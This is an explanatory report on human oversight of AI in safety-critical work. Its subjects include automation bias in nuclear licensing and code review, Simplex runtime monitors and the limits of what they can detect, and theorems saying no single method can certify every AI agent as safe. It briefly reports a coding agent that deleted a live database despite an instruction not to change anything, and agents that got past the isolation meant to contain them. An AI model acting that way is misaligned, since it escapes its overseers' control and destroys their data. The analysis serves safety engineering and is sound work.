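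Stein recommends all three measures but doesn't report a trial of any of them in nuclear review. Personal responsibility has more experimental support. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, summarises flight-simulator experiments in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. People who were taught about the bias and encouraged to verify the system also did better. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, since instruction can reduce a bias without eliminating it. Crews were as prone to the bias as individuals, so adding a second signature may achieve less than making one person clearly answerable.

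### More work than anyone can read

All these measures take time, and AI tends to leave reviewers with less of it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of code changes each completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

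| Measure | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proposed changes | Baseline | 3.1 times baseline |
| Number of developers who reviewed changes | Baseline | 1.5 times baseline |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a person wrote a review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated AI reviewer examined | 19% | 84% |

The load on each reviewer about doubled. Together, these figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume three times as large. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers could apparently give real attention to only a fixed number of changes, and approved the rest.

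The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. One explanation is that much of the earlier review had been unnecessary. Another is that the harm takes longer to appear, and He and colleagues note that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company sells customer-support software, where a fault that surfaces after six months is a nuisance, but a late-surfacing fault in a reactor's shutdown system could be much worse.

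There was less scrutiny across the whole process, and reviewers were not especially lenient towards AI. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were as likely as the others to receive a human review and took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion.

Evidence from open-source AI projects is similar but harder to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with a trace of AI. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share of changes that people reviewed fell below 30%. But it was only about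 50% for the same group in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so the group was already working with less review than others.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 24 developers with heavy review loads described fatigue and reviews that were shallow or never happened. They also said AI helped them understand changes and decide where to look. Some companies have given up human review altogether. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

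A safety-critical company can't do that if its standard requires an approver. Its records would show a human approval for every document, however little attention each one received, so the company could suffer the same decline without noticing. Stein suggests tracking how often reviewers accept, alter or dispute the AI's output. A company could also limit how many AI-written documents each reviewer receives in a week. That would protect the review but give up some of the speed.

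### What the law expects of the approver

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The experiments suggest that this awareness will help somewhat, but it is a modest safeguard if the overseer has 200 other results to examine the same day.

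Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on such a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and those are the uses where someone could lose their liberty because of a wrong match. Like the other duties for high-risk systems, Article 14 won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

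The word "separately" is important because two checkers catch more false matches when their mistakes are independent. If each would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 9%. But both start with the same two photographs and the machine's suggestion that they show one person. If the faces are so alike that the software wrongly matched them, both people may well make the same mistake, and the share they both confirm would then be closer to 30%. A stricter check would mix the machine's match with similar faces and ask each person to pick one, or none.

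US state laws generally require a licensed professional engineer to seal certain engineering documents, and allow engineers to seal only work done under their "responsible charge." The model law for state licensing boards defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that an engineer who had no part in the design and only reviews documents after others have prepared them doesn't meet the standard.

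Under that reading, an engineer can't lawfully seal an AI system's finished design just because it looks right. She has to direct the work, which would include choosing the inputs and assumptions and making the engineering decisions herself. That makes her answerable for the design, but it also makes her one of its designers, so a second engineer still has to do any independent check the rules require.

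An engineer's duty covers what equipment does after she has approved it. In NSPE's *The Engineer’s Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), Yates describes a 2023 incident at an Australian coal mine in which autonomous trucks lost their network connection and an excavator operator left his cab during the outage. The connection came back as he was returning, and a truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. Yates wants engineers who approve such designs to ask what authority governs the return to autonomous operation and whether anyone could reconstruct the decision afterwards. If the supplier has no answer, the engineer should record that as a finding.

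### A licence application in one day

Nuclear licensing is a difficult case for these ideas because the documents are long, the experts are few and governments want faster decisions. NuScale Power spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on its application to certify one reactor design, and the NRC asked over 4,000 questions about it (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*).

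The US Department of Energy has tested AI for drafting licence applications. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a team used AI to convert a safety analysis into a 208-page application in one day, which the department says usually takes a team four to six weeks. The department worked with two national laboratories, Microsoft, a company called Everstar and the NRC.

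The safety analysis already existed, so the AI was rearranging an argument that people had made, which is easier than making a new one. FedScoop doesn't report how many errors the draft contained or how long people spent checking it. An engineer who checks ten pages an hour would need almost three working days for 208 pages, so the review would take longer than the writing. A manager who had promised the application in a day would find it hard to justify a three-day review.

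The NRC took part in the test, and a regulator has good reasons to learn how applicants' tools work before it receives their output. But if it helps develop a tool, its staff may find it harder to reject what the tool produces, much as an assessor who suggests a design change must later judge their own idea.

The NRC describes its own use of AI as assistance. Its tools include Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house program called SimplifAI. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, told a workshop that success would mean reviewers finding relevant information faster, without compromising the quality or independence of the agency's decisions. She wants employees to know how to challenge a result and "when human judgment must prevail", as quoted in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

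An assistant that may search but not approve can still influence the approval, because a reviewer can't weigh a document that the search didn't return. Suppose ten old reports describe a valve sticking, and the assistant finds the seven that use the word "valve" but not the three that use a part number instead. The reviewer sees seven incidents and has no sign that there were more. The assistant's permissions would not prevent this omission. The NRC could estimate how often such omissions happen by having staff search by hand for a sample of questions and comparing the results.

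### Sorting a plant's defect reports

Nuclear plants also use AI on reports that never go to the regulator. Workers write a condition report whenever they find something wrong. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* notes that the problems range from broken office chairs to leaks, and that experienced staff spend tens of hours reviewing the reports. The staff decide which reports describe a condition that could affect safety, how urgent each one is and who should deal with it. Federal quality rules require the plant to identify such conditions promptly and correct them.

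Software can now do part of this sorting. *Backlogs are risk*, by Nuclearn, which sells such software, bases its savings estimate on about 40 reports a day, 15 minutes of manual screening for each, and automatic screening of about half. That would save five hours a day, or about 1,800 hours a year. A claim that software can sort 87% of reports also circulates, but it is hard to trace to a published measurement, and the figure would not show how many reports were sorted correctly. Much of the available evidence comes from interested parties. Nuclearn itself prepared *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) under contract to EPRI, a research institute.

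Jerrold Vincent, a founder of Nuclearn, says in Appleyard's *Working smarter in nuclear* that most such work in the plants "wasn't technical, it was matching patterns". That is surely true of the broken chair. But Idaho National Laboratory's (2024) plan for automating maintenance work treats the steps as decisions and maps each one to an AI function. One step is to compare a new condition with old ones to see whether it has happened before. The answer could determine whether engineers treat a leak as an isolated fault or look for a common cause.

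Sorting reports is therefore already a safety decision whenever a low rating means nobody qualified will look at the report again. An engineer will notice within minutes if the software rates a broken chair as urgent, but if it rates a leak as housekeeping, the report goes to the wrong queue and everyone who handles it later has a reason to ignore it.

At Nuclearn's assumed volume, software would sort about 7,300 reports a year, and with an error rate of one in a thousand it would missort about seven. Checking ten automatically sorted reports a week would be sensible, but it would take more than a year to confirm an error rate that low. After a year with no errors among 520 checked reports, the plant could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 0.6%, or roughly 42 reports a year.

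A safer arrangement would let the software raise a report's priority but lower it only in categories that people have approved in advance, such as office furniture. The plant would save less time, but a person would still judge the cases where an unnoticed mistake could do harm.

### The call for a ban

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, wants the US government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. Its paper *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* gives two main reasons. The first is that language models invent facts and overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and in nuclear work even a tiny error can compromise a safety threshold. The second is that licensing exists to make operators take responsibility for the risks and demonstrate that they control them.

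Developers and officials reply that a person checks the output. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily in October 2026 that AI gets a document "between 70 and 90% of the way there" and that the expert who examines it is ultimately responsible. Harter built reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming. Bill Gates, TerraPower's founder, said that month that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to help with permit paperwork. Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, said that staff experts are "always validating" what the tools produce.

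AI Now's argument about accuracy is the weaker of its two arguments. It relies on tests of models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. Human authors also make mistakes, and a ban would prevent uses that could improve safety, such as searching an application for contradictions that a tired reader would miss.

Its argument about responsibility doesn't depend on how accurate the models are. The replies don't fully answer it because they rely on an expert's attention, which declines as the tool improves and the volume of work grows. An expert given a document that is 90% finished also has to find the 10% that is wrong, which can take longer than writing those parts from scratch. De Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming who works with the same laboratory, has a more convincing safeguard. Her group tests its AI tools on calculations whose answers it already knows.

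Samantha Fowler, a Wyoming resident who follows the industry, asked Cowboy State Daily what would stop AI from expanding once people rely on it for smaller things. The sorting software is a reason to take her question seriously, because a plant can raise the automated share from half to nearly all without any single step looking like a transfer of authority.

On this evidence, a complete ban on AI drafting goes further than necessary. But regulators have better grounds to restrict AI than the replies suggest. They could require proof that people actually reviewed an AI-drafted application before accepting it. The applicant might have to name the engineer responsible for each chapter, report how long the checking took, and show how many planted errors the reviewers found.

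### When the agents deal with each other

A formal question from NRC staff about an application passes through several layers of management, and one cycle of question and answer typically takes 60 to 90 days. In June 2026, Dave and colleagues at Argonne and Idaho national laboratories, with Energy Department funding, proposed that AI agents for the applicant and the regulator exchange much of this information directly.

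1. Each organisation keeps its own documents and agents, which the other side can't read.
2. An agent sends a signed message through a shared host, which adds it to a permanent record that nobody can alter unnoticed.
3. For routine matters, the agents ask and answer without a person's authorisation, although authorised staff can watch and intervene.
4. Before a binding act, such as a formal request to the applicant, the agent sends a summary to a named official. The task can't proceed until that person signs.

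In a pilot with a mock application, the regulator's agent asked about software that detects faults in a sodium purification system. The applicant's agent gave a false-alarm probability of 1% and a window of 100 readings, taken one per second, and said there would be less than one false alarm a day. If the detector makes one decision per window, it makes 864 a day, and a 1% probability would produce nearly nine false alarms. The numbers could be consistent if the detector decides much less often, but the regulator's agent didn't ask how often it decides. It asked how quickly the software would detect faults and whether simulations had validated the settings. The applicant's agent said they had, and the exchange closed as resolved after two rounds that together took less than two minutes.

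A human reviewer might have missed the discrepancy too, but no person had to judge the answer adequate before the regulator's agent closed the question. The protocol requires a signature for the agent to press a point formally, but not for it to accept an answer. Wrongly accepting an answer is worse for safety than wrongly pressing a point.

The pilot did better in its other scenario. The regulator's agent asked twice for evidence that the software had been properly tested, learned that the test reports lacked an independent quality review, and drafted a formal request for a person to approve.

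Dave and colleagues estimate that the protocol would cut the cost of a large review from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million, and its length from 42 months to 15. The savings depend on how much labour AI can replace, which they estimated from studies of other kinds of work. In their middle case, the protocol eliminates about 246,000 of some 355,000 hours of human work, including 55% of the hours spent on entirely novel questions. The calculation omits the cost of undetected errors.

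They also point out that 95% of the 1,236 licensing documents they analysed proceeded "without blocking issues", and treat this as the opportunity for automation. A blocking issue here means waiting for something external, such as guidance from the NRC or data from a vendor, so a question can be complex without having one. They estimate that only 36% of questions are routine or standard, while 57% are complex and 7% novel.

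The two organisations would remain legally separate, with different employers, private files and officials who answer for what they sign. They might keep much less of their statistical independence. The protocol lets each side design its own agents, so both could run the same model and overlook the same thing. The pilot can't show how serious this would be, because one team built both sides. The official at the checkpoint would also start from an agent's summary, which is the situation that produces automation bias. The projected schedule assumes experts can review three novel questions a day. Raising that to six would save about three weeks, after which the queue of complex questions would limit the schedule, so there would be constant pressure to sign faster.

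The permanent record is an improvement on phone calls and scattered emails, and the NRC could use it to restore some of what the protocol removes. NRC engineers could take a random sample of the exchanges that agents had closed, read the questions and answers without seeing the agents' conclusions, and decide whether each answer was good enough. The NRC could also list subjects on which no agent may close an exchange, starting with any claim that a safety limit has been met.

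## When a bounded function may act without approval

Even if AI agents may not make some decisions alone, there are presumably others that they may. People already let airbags and reactor trips act without approval, but nobody can test a learned controller as thoroughly as those devices. Regulators have not yet agreed on what evidence would justify letting an AI function act alone anyway, within limits that others have set.

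Most proposals surround the AI function with simpler parts that engineers can analyse completely. They base the safety argument on those parts, so they don't need to show that the AI function is reliable.

### A complex controller and a simple monitor

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller runs the system because it performs well, while a simpler component monitors it. If the system nears the edge of its safe region, a proven fallback takes over. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) traces the design's later use in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft with functions too complex to certify by the usual methods, applies the same idea under the name run-time assurance.

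Suppose an AI controller runs the heater on a chemical vessel whose pressure must stay below 10 bar. The design would work like this:

1. Once a minute, the controller reads the sensors and proposes a heater setting.
2. A runtime monitor, which is a short conventional program, compares the proposal with fixed limits. It also reads the vessel's pressure every second.
3. If the proposal and the pressure are both acceptable, a switch passes the setting to the heater.
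4. If either is unacceptable, the switch disconnects the controller, and the fallback turns the heater off and opens the cooling valve.
5. The controller gets the heater back only under conditions that the plant's engineers chose beforehand, for instance after an operator has found the cause.

The monitor has to act before the pressure reaches 10 bar. Up to a second may pass before its next reading, and the switch and heater need two more. If the pressure can rise by 0.2 bar a second, it can rise by 0.6 bar before the heater is off. Heat stored in the metal might add another 0.5 bar, so the threshold can be no higher than 8.9 bar. A much lower threshold would leave more room for error, but it would also interrupt so many good batches that someone might eventually switch the monitor off.

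The monitor doesn't look for the best heater setting, so it can be simple enough for engineers to verify by existing methods. They don't have to qualify the controller, for the same reason that a company with a sound checker doesn't have to qualify the AI that writes its programs. If the monitor and fallback work, a bad controller will ruin batches but not burst the vessel.

### One in a million, if the failures are independent

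Suppose the controller proposes an unsafe setting in 1 decision out of 100, and the monitor misses 1 unsafe proposal in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, an unsafe setting reaches the heater in one decision in a million. At one decision a minute, that is about once every two years. At one decision a second, it is about once every 12 days. Judging the risk therefore requires knowing how often the function makes decisions as well as its failure rate per decision.

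Shared hardware can also cause the covariance problem. Suppose the controller and the monitor read the same pressure transmitter, and it sticks at a normal reading during 1 decision in 100,000. While it is stuck, the controller turns the heater up and the monitor finds nothing wrong. The number of unsafe settings that get through rises from 1 to 11 per million decisions, or about one every nine weeks.

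Perfecting the monitor's program would remove only one of those eleven failures. Giving the monitor its own transmitter, preferably of a different type, would remove most of the other ten. In either case, the relief valve would still offer some protection, because the pressure acts directly on its spring without a transmitter.

### What the monitor can't detect

A monitor can respond only to differences that appear in its readings. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for AI systems that might drift from their authorised goal. If two runs leave exactly the same record but only one has drifted, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help, so someone has to bring in information from outside that record.

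In the vessel, the missing information might be the thickness of the steel. If corrosion has thinned the wall until it can hold only 8 bar, the monitor will still allow 8.5 bar and every reading will look normal. Settings that are acceptable individually can also do harm in sequence. If heating and cooling the vessel fifty times a day were profitable, a controller might do so and crack it through fatigue without ever exceeding a limit. Engineers can make the monitor count heating cycles, but only if they have thought of fatigue.

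The design also needs a safe state for the fallback to reach. Turning off the heater works if the heater is causing the pressure to rise. If the chemicals have begun to react and produce their own heat, the pressure may keep rising with the heater off. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying. In cases like these, the monitor has to intervene much earlier, while the fallback still has time to work, and the engineers have to show that the fallback works safely from every state in which it might take over.

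### Thirty thousand failure-free demands

The monitor's miss rate of 1 in 10,000 needs evidence too. Supporting a failure probability below that limit with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent demands (occasions when the monitor has to act) without a failure. This figure comes from the rule behind Tan's sample sizes, which divides 3 by the limit. IEC 61508 sets the same limit of 1 in 10,000 as the weakest performance acceptable at SIL 4 for a safety function that acts only rarely.

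The test is hard to pass even for a good monitor. If the true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, the monitor would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 demands. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the allowed rate. After a single failure, the engineers would need about 47,000 demands in total to support the same claim.

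If the controller proposes an unsafe setting once in 100 decisions, 30,000 demands on the monitor will take 3 million decisions, or nearly six years at one decision a minute. Testing the whole system directly for a failure rate of one in a million would also take 3 million decisions. So dividing the system into a controller and a monitor saves testing time only if the engineers create the demands themselves, in a simulator or on a test rig, instead of waiting for the controller to produce them.

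Simulated demands count only if they resemble the real ones and differ enough from one another. Replaying one pressure rise 30,000 times is closer to a single trial than to 30,000. Updating the AI model can also invalidate the count, even if the monitor is unchanged, because the updated controller may make new kinds of unsafe proposals. The monitor's past record may be a poor guide to whether it will catch them.

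### Proof, and the impossibility theorem

A proof that covers every possible input would avoid this problem. Several mathematical papers in 2026, including *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, argued that no single program can certify every AI agent that will remain safe.

Li and colleagues' version of the argument uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no single program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. For any program, there could be an agent that simulates it step by step while pursuing an authorised goal, and switches to another goal if the simulated program finishes. The agent will keep its authorised goal forever only if the program never finishes. A certifier that could correctly determine whether every such agent will keep its goal could therefore also determine whether any program will finish, which is impossible.

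Letting the certifier give no answer in difficult cases doesn't fully solve the problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers certification methods that may run forever on some agents but are correct whenever they answer. Every such method fails to certify at least one safe agent, which the paper constructs from the method by giving the agent access to its own description. For example, the agent could search for its own certificate and misbehave only if it found one. A method that makes no mistakes can never certify this agent, so the agent never finds a certificate, never misbehaves, and is therefore safe.

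These results apply to a single general method that must work for an unrestricted range of agents and, in Li and colleagues' case, over an unlimited future. They don't show that any particular agent is impossible to certify. *Pandora's Toolbox* acknowledges that the safety of a single agent is a single proposition, which someone might in principle prove. Engineers can also restrict the kind of system they certify or the length of time the certification covers, or they can accept the theorem's conclusion and use a checker that sometimes rejects safe actions.

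Suppose the vessel's monitor bases its decision only on the current readings of three sensors, each with 4,096 possible values. A computer that checked a million combinations a second would get through all of them, about 69 billion, in 19 hours. With this monitor, nobody has to certify the AI controller, but the plant will make less product because the monitor will reject some heater settings that would have been harmless.

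*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that engineers can check a general system at a given moment, but no algorithm can guarantee in advance that a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. Lasting certification is possible only for narrow systems that have stopped changing. Having a second general AI supervise the first doesn't help, because the supervisor needs certifying too. A company that wants a lasting proof should therefore freeze the parts the proof covers and treat each new version as a new case.

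### Safe use of AI, or safe AI

If the safety argument can rest on the monitor, making the AI itself trustworthy may seem less important. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, go further and argue that engineers should stop trying to align AI models and concentrate on using them safely. They consider aligning an opaque model intractable. Engineers can assure conventional software because they know exactly how it works, but they don't know this about a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore argue that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside.

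How well this works depends on how much of the system is AI. In a self-driving car, conventional engineering surrounds the AI, and much of the checking can be conventional too. But a guard that has to confirm there is no pedestrian ahead must recognise pedestrians, which is difficult without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby would then use a second AI component that differs from the first, although how much it really differs is uncertain. At the other extreme are general-purpose agents that write software or handle correspondence. A correct result for such work is hard even to specify, so a guard may have nothing definite to check.

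The argument is persuasive for the vessel, where a few measurements capture most of the danger, but it has two weaknesses for more capable systems. First, an agent that can use tools may be able to interfere with its guard, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got past the isolation meant to contain them. Second, the model's own behaviour determines how often the guard has to block an unsafe action. If the controller proposed unsafe settings in half its decisions instead of 1 in 100, the same guard would let through fifty times as many. Making the model safer and guarding it better both lower the final failure rate, so a company has good reason to do both.

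*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It found that guards such as formal verification and runtime monitoring were integrated only to a limited extent in all four fields.

### Three schemes for grading autonomy

A company with a monitor still has to decide which functions to trust to it. Three schemes can help, and each grades something different.

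The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares authority with people. In its 2024 guidance, level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works with a person as a team, and level 3 AI is advanced automation. At level 3A, a person has limited authority and steps in after an alert, and at level 3B nobody supervises. The guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, so an aircraft maker can use it to classify an unsupervised function but not to find out what evidence that function needs.

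ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, asks where the AI sits in relation to the safety function:

- **Usage level A:** The AI is part of the safety-related system during operation. It may make the safety function's decisions (A1) or only support it, for instance with diagnostics (A2).
- **Usage level B:** Engineers use the AI only while developing the safety-related system.
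- **Usage level C:** The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **Usage level D:** The AI is outside the safety function, and isolation prevents it from having any effect.

The vessel's AI controller would be at level C, because its mistakes determine how often the monitor has to act. An AI monitor would be at level A1 and need much stronger evidence. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

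Ghanem grades individual actions. An action's highest permissible level of autonomy depends on five criteria:

- **Consequence:** how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong
- **Reversibility:** whether people can undo the action, and how quickly
- **Time-criticality:** whether the decision has to come before a competent person could review it
- **Verifiability:** whether something independent of the AI can check the property that matters
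- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important condition, because an error that can be undone is a setback rather than lasting damage. He describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze, despite an instruction not to change anything. A stored snapshot made it possible to recover the data, and the vendor then separated development from live data and made changes easier to undo.

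His levels run from L0, where a person does everything, to L4, where the machine acts and people hear about it afterwards, if at all. At L1 the machine advises, and at L2 a person approves each action. At L3 the machine acts within an envelope that an accountable person sets, and people can stop it and audit a sample of its actions. Changing the envelope, replacing a model or disabling a control always requires a human decision.

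| Scheme | What it grades | Where unapproved action belongs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Division of authority between people and AI | Mainly level 3 | Evidence for level 3 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | The AI's relation to the safety function | A1 if the AI makes the safety decision; C if it only affects how often the safety function must act | Whether a person has to approve each action |
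| Ghanem | Each kind of action | L3 within an envelope; L4 for low-risk actions | What counts as "high" or "low" |

The schemes are compatible, and Ghanem's comes closest to answering the question a plant manager would ask. It is easy to adopt because each organisation defines "high" and "low" for itself. But two companies could then rate the same action differently and both comply, which makes results hard to compare, as he acknowledges.

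All three schemes give more freedom to a function that does less. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between the level of autonomy and its scope. A robot vacuum cleaner that only crosses a room and avoids obstacles can work entirely alone, while one that also plans around the household's day may sometimes need to ask a person.

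### An easy case and a hard one

In the easy case, a cyber-defence agent blocks a network address for 15 minutes after a burst of failed logins. In the hard case, the agent suspects that an attacker has taken over the controller of a cooling pump at a chemical plant. It could disconnect the controller, but that would stop the pump.

| Criterion | Block an address for 15 minutes | Disconnect the pump's controller |
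|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low: someone may be unable to log in for a while | High: the vessel may overheat |
| Reversibility | High: the block expires by itself | Low: restarting the pump may not stop a reaction that has begun |
| Time-criticality | High: an attacker can try thousands of passwords in a minute | High: the attacker could damage the plant within minutes |
| Verifiability | High: a simple program can count failed logins | Low: a faulty sensor could look much the same as an attack |
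| Adversarial exposure | High: an attacker may forge an address | High: an attacker may imitate a takeover |
| Highest level | L3 | L1 |

Ghanem places temporary blocking at L3. The envelope needs care because an attacker could forge traffic that seems to come from a hospital and make the agent block the hospital. The company could list addresses that the agent may never block and cap the number of blocks per hour. It should also limit renewals, because the agent could otherwise make a 15-minute block permanent by renewing it repeatedly.

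The pump doesn't qualify for L3 because the action is neither reversible nor verifiable. L2 requires enough time for an informed approval, which the operator may not have. That leaves L1, where the agent can only warn. If the danger can't wait for a person to act on the warning, something other than the agent has to deal with it. Under Ghanem's rules, the machine may not take an action outside the envelope without approval, even when the action can't wait.

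The action might qualify for L3 if the plant's engineers added a standby pump that starts automatically and a flow meter with no network connection. The standby pump would make disconnection largely reversible, and the meter would show whether the main pump was doing what its controller reported. Without these additions, the plant should rely on a conventional shutdown system that the attacker can't reach. Ghanem designed the criteria for software security and warns that physical systems would need separate treatment, because people often can't reverse what happens in them.

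The criteria also apply to one kind of action at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in a row. Li and colleagues propose a limit on how many it may take between checks. If each step is right with probability at least p, given that all the earlier ones were, then L steps are all right with probability at least p<sup>L</sup>. To keep p<sup>L</sup> at or above a target τ, L can't exceed ln τ / ln p, rounded down. Checks can be at most 13 steps apart if p is 95% and the target is 50%, and at most 51 steps apart if p is 99.9% and the target is 95%. An irreversible step needs a check before it, wherever it falls in the sequence.

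### Reactors with nobody on site

The most ambitious proposed use of these ideas in the nuclear industry is in microreactors, which are small, sometimes transportable reactors that could supply energy to places such as remote settlements and military bases. On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed rules for them, known as Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The NRC's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, states that applicants could include design features and programmes for operating a reactor remotely or autonomously.

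Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in October. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the NRC completed a different rule that month, the first major change to its reactor regulations under the 2025 executive order on nuclear licensing.

To qualify, a reactor would have to meet two entry criteria, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The applicant would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan. The reactor could contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium in total. Six further design attributes cover matters such as controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat.

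The draft would also create a category of "operator-independent" plants. *Part 57*, Devanney's critical commentary on the draft, explains that a plant qualifies if the NRC determines that it needs no operator action to stay within the dose limit. Any employee who had completed the plant's own training programme could then run it, and the site could in theory have no staff. According to Power Magazine, one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

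This approach avoids having to calculate an AI component's probability of failure inside a nuclear plant, which nobody can do. If the reactor cools itself and stays within the dose limit whatever the operator fails to do, the safety case doesn't need that figure. The evidence concerns physics, which engineers can calculate and test much more easily.

But a wrong action could still do harm in a plant that needs no operator action. A faulty AI controller might withdraw the control rods at the worst moment, or repeatedly change the power in a way that weakens the fuel. The accident analysis for an autonomous plant should therefore include the worst sequence of commands that the controller could send. Better still, the hardware could make the most dangerous commands impossible to carry out, for instance by limiting how fast the rods can move.

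The proposal would relax several other safeguards at the same time. Applicants could use industry-approved quality programmes instead of Appendix B, which requires someone other than the designer to verify a design. Plants could make more changes without a licence amendment, and the NRC would rely on targeted inspections instead of resident inspectors. Each of these measures may be reasonable for a small reactor that can do little harm, but together they would leave fewer people able to notice that a plant no longer matched the analysis its autonomy depended on.

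### Dividing authority into three tiers

Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the software company MSBAI, propose a way to divide authority in such a plant. Applied to a microreactor that supplies a small town, it might work like this:

1. **Learned models propose.** A model predicts the town's evening demand and suggests raising the reactor's power.
2. **A rules engine can veto.** A conventional program compares the suggestion with hard limits on power, temperature and rate of change. No expected benefit can outweigh a broken limit.
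3. **Validated physics decides.** A tested simulation predicts how the reactor would respond, and the command goes ahead only if the prediction stays within the safe range.

The simulation extends the Simplex pattern by predicting a command's later effects, whereas a monitor that checks only the present state might allow a command that causes trouble ten minutes later. But the simulation has to run faster than the reactor changes, it is reliable only within its validated range, and a faulty sensor can cause errors in it as easily as in the learned model.

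The evidence so far comes mostly from other fields. In one test, the system set up airflow simulations for 100 aircraft shapes it had not seen before, and the share that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%. That is a large improvement for engineers who can rerun the other 26, but it is little evidence about controlling a reactor. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the reactor application remain research targets.

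The paper's abstract also claims that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". The body of the paper describes the sources more cautiously, as a mixture that includes a gap assessment, a proposed rule and regulators' concept papers. In the proposed design, a person still approves consequential actions and can override the system. For a reactor with no staff on site, someone would have to decide which actions are consequential enough to wait for a distant operator, and what the reactor should do if the connection fails.

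### The case for letting machines act

Speed is the simplest argument for authorisation. Ghanem describes the final of a 2025 US government contest in which AI systems found and repaired security flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws. Because a bad repair in a contest does no damage, the result shows what such systems can do but not how often they would break a working service.

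People also make mistakes, especially when they have too much to approve. Suppose an agent blocks 1,000 addresses a day and a reviewer has five hours. She can spend 18 seconds approving each block, or let the agent act and spend six minutes examining each of 50 blocks chosen at random. If one recurring fault affects 2% of the blocks, her sample has a 64% chance of including an example on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. Ghanem predicts that audits like this would catch more errors than individual approval when there are many actions, but he presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. The argument applies only to actions that people can undo, since the audit comes afterwards.

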